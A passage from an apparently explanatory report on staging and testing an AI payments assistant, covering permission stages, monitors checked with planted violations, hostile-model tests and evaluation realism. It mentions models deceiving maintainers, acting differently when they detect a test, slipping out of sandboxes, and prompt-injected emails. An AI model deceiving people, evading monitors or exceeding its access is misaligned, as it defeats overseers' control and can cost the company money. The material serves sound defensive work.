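| Simulated web and dummy accounts | 3,000 clean runs across at least 1,000 different scenarios; payment rules that hold against a hostile model | Use of a password nobody issued; a payment that gets past the rules |
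| Approved live sites, with no credentials | Two clean weeks of logs; a monitor that catches 95 of 100 planted violations; a successful stop drill | A connection to an unapproved site; an attempt to open an account or upload a file |
| Read-only access to the invoice mailbox and bank balance | Eight weeks of draft payments, each checked by the bookkeeper | Private data in an outgoing request; a draft payment to the wrong account |
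| Payments to existing suppliers, up to £2,000 each and £4,000 a day | A clean check of the bank account every working morning | A payment with no genuine bill; an attempt to change a limit; an alert that nobody clears within 30 minutes |

The dummy accounts in the simulation should have the same permissions the assistant will have in the final stage. The scenarios should cover all four routes to harm: a dishonest employee asks the assistant to pay an invented supplier, an attacker rewrites malicious emails after each failure, a colleague's password is in an old message, and two suppliers have nearly the same name. Some bills should be impossible to pay properly, and some runs should last for days or involve several copies of the assistant sharing a folder.

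The company should also run a test in which it replaces the assistant's model with one instructed to steal. If this hostile model can't get money to a new account, the payment rules will stop such transfers no matter how often a real attacker fools the assistant. This test takes less work than estimating the attack success rate, and its result stays valid longer because it depends more on the bank and the harness than on the model.

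If the assistant fails a scenario, the company should fix the cause and then test with new scenarios, because passing the old ones would show only that this particular failure was fixed.

In the second stage, the company plants violations to measure how many the monitor misses. It can then correct its later counts for those misses instead of assuming that no alerts means no failures. Live websites also differ from the simulation in ways nobody anticipated, and the assistant can do little damage to them while it has no credentials and can only fetch pages.

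Read-only access is still risky because the assistant now has private data, text from strangers and a connection through which data could leave. The company can plant a fake bank password in the mailbox and set an alert for any attempt to use it. Meanwhile, the bookkeeper makes all the payments and compares each one with the assistant's draft.

Eight weeks would produce only 160 drafts. Even if all of them were right, the zero-failure bound would still allow an error rate of 1.9%, or about 19 wrong payments a year. To bring that down to one a year, the company would need 3,000 clean drafts, which would take almost three years. It could gather most of that evidence much faster by having the assistant draft payments for the last three years of invoices. Old invoices won't contain next year's frauds, but they do contain the company's own suppliers, currencies and mistakes.

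In the last stage, the daily limit caps the company's losses between one morning's check and the next at £4,000, which no test score could guarantee. The cap applies whether the cause is a mistake, overreach or an attack, as long as the bank enforces the limit and the assistant can't change it.

### After a model update

When the developer replaces the model, the company should repeat the whole first stage, including the attempts to bypass the sandbox and the payment rules, because the new model may be better at bypassing them. It should also replay the old invoices and retest the monitor on the planted violations, since the new model may write out less of its reasoning. The bank's limits need only a quick check, because the model doesn't operate them.

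Repeating all the live stages for every new model would be impractical. A new flagship model comes out every ten or eleven weeks, so eight weeks of drafting would leave each one only two or three weeks to pay bills. Instead, the new model can draft payments while the old one keeps paying bills, until the bookkeeper has enough comparisons. The company could also skip some versions.

Either approach requires the developer to let customers stay on a fixed version and to announce changes. Customers also need test results for any substitute model, such as the one that answers when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1. The assistant should also go through the simulation again when it gets a new tool or a wider permission, even if the model hasn't changed.

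### Realism or isolation

The safest test environment has no connection to real systems, but a model without internet access may look less capable than it is. An isolated model may also recognise that it is in a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did in AISI's exercises, and behave differently as a result.

The argument for isolating tests is that outsiders never agreed to take part in them. The software maintainers whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no say in whether AISI's tests needed to be realistic.

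All three organisations now accept some loss of realism. Anthropic keeps tests offline by default and will consider internet access only if it and the partner can reliably detect and stop a model that goes outside its scope. AISI is building finer network controls into its hacking exercises to keep them realistic without giving models access to the whole internet. OpenAI describes its approach to training as "building an offline world", and leaves live use until the staff stage.

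A tester can reduce the conflict further by testing hacking ability and behavior on the live internet separately. Measuring a model's full hacking ability may require switching off its safeguards, but the tester can copy most of what it needs from the internet, mainly tools and documentation, into the sandbox. Testing how an agent behaves on the live internet requires real websites, but the tester can leave the safeguards on and give it ordinary work. In its July exercise, AISI combined the most dangerous part of each test, an open connection and disabled classifiers, and told the agents to attack.

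Some researchers and partners use models online with reduced safeguards, and with the tests separated this way, neither kind reproduces that situation. To cover it, testers could set up decoy companies on the public internet and let the agent reach only those. The websites would be real, and everybody affected would have agreed to take part.

### If no test is enough

Some critics would go further and restrict access whatever the tests show, because clean results can't rule out a rare failure or a determined attacker. On this view, a company should decide how much loss it could tolerate, give the agent no access that could cause more, and treat a good test result only as added reassurance. AISI comes close to this position when it writes that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

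Such a limit is right for credentials that can move large sums, but restrictions need testing as well. OpenAI thought its agents were offline in July, and Anthropic thought the same of its own. A company that trusts its restrictions without trying to break them makes the same mistake as one that trusts its model. Restrictions also can't prevent all harm, because an email assistant is useless without access to the mailbox, and any useful level of access leaves some risk. Tests can show which of two models causes less harm and which faults are common enough to fix before anyone relies on the agent.

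Developers object that adequate testing takes time and that delay also harms people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers. If a developer holds back a model that can find security flaws, hospitals and power companies may still have those flaws in their systems when criminals get a model of similar ability.

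Security work also slows the companies' research and product development. OpenAI says its new security standards were very costly and delayed frontier research. Before July, Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing most new features.

There are strong reasons to get a model to defenders quickly, but they have much less bearing on how much access it should have there. A hospital can have a model search a copy of its software for flaws inside a sealed sandbox, then have its own staff install the repairs. This provides most of the benefit without giving the agent an administrator's password. Delay does more harm when the defence has to act on live systems, for example by shutting out an intruder at night, and a company might reasonably accept weaker evidence before granting a credential that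 can only disconnect machines.

In routine office tasks, waiting usually creates little extra work. During the eight weeks of read-only access, the assistant still finds the invoices, compares the account numbers and prepares the payments. The bookkeeper has to approve 160 payments, which takes a little over five hours at two minutes each.
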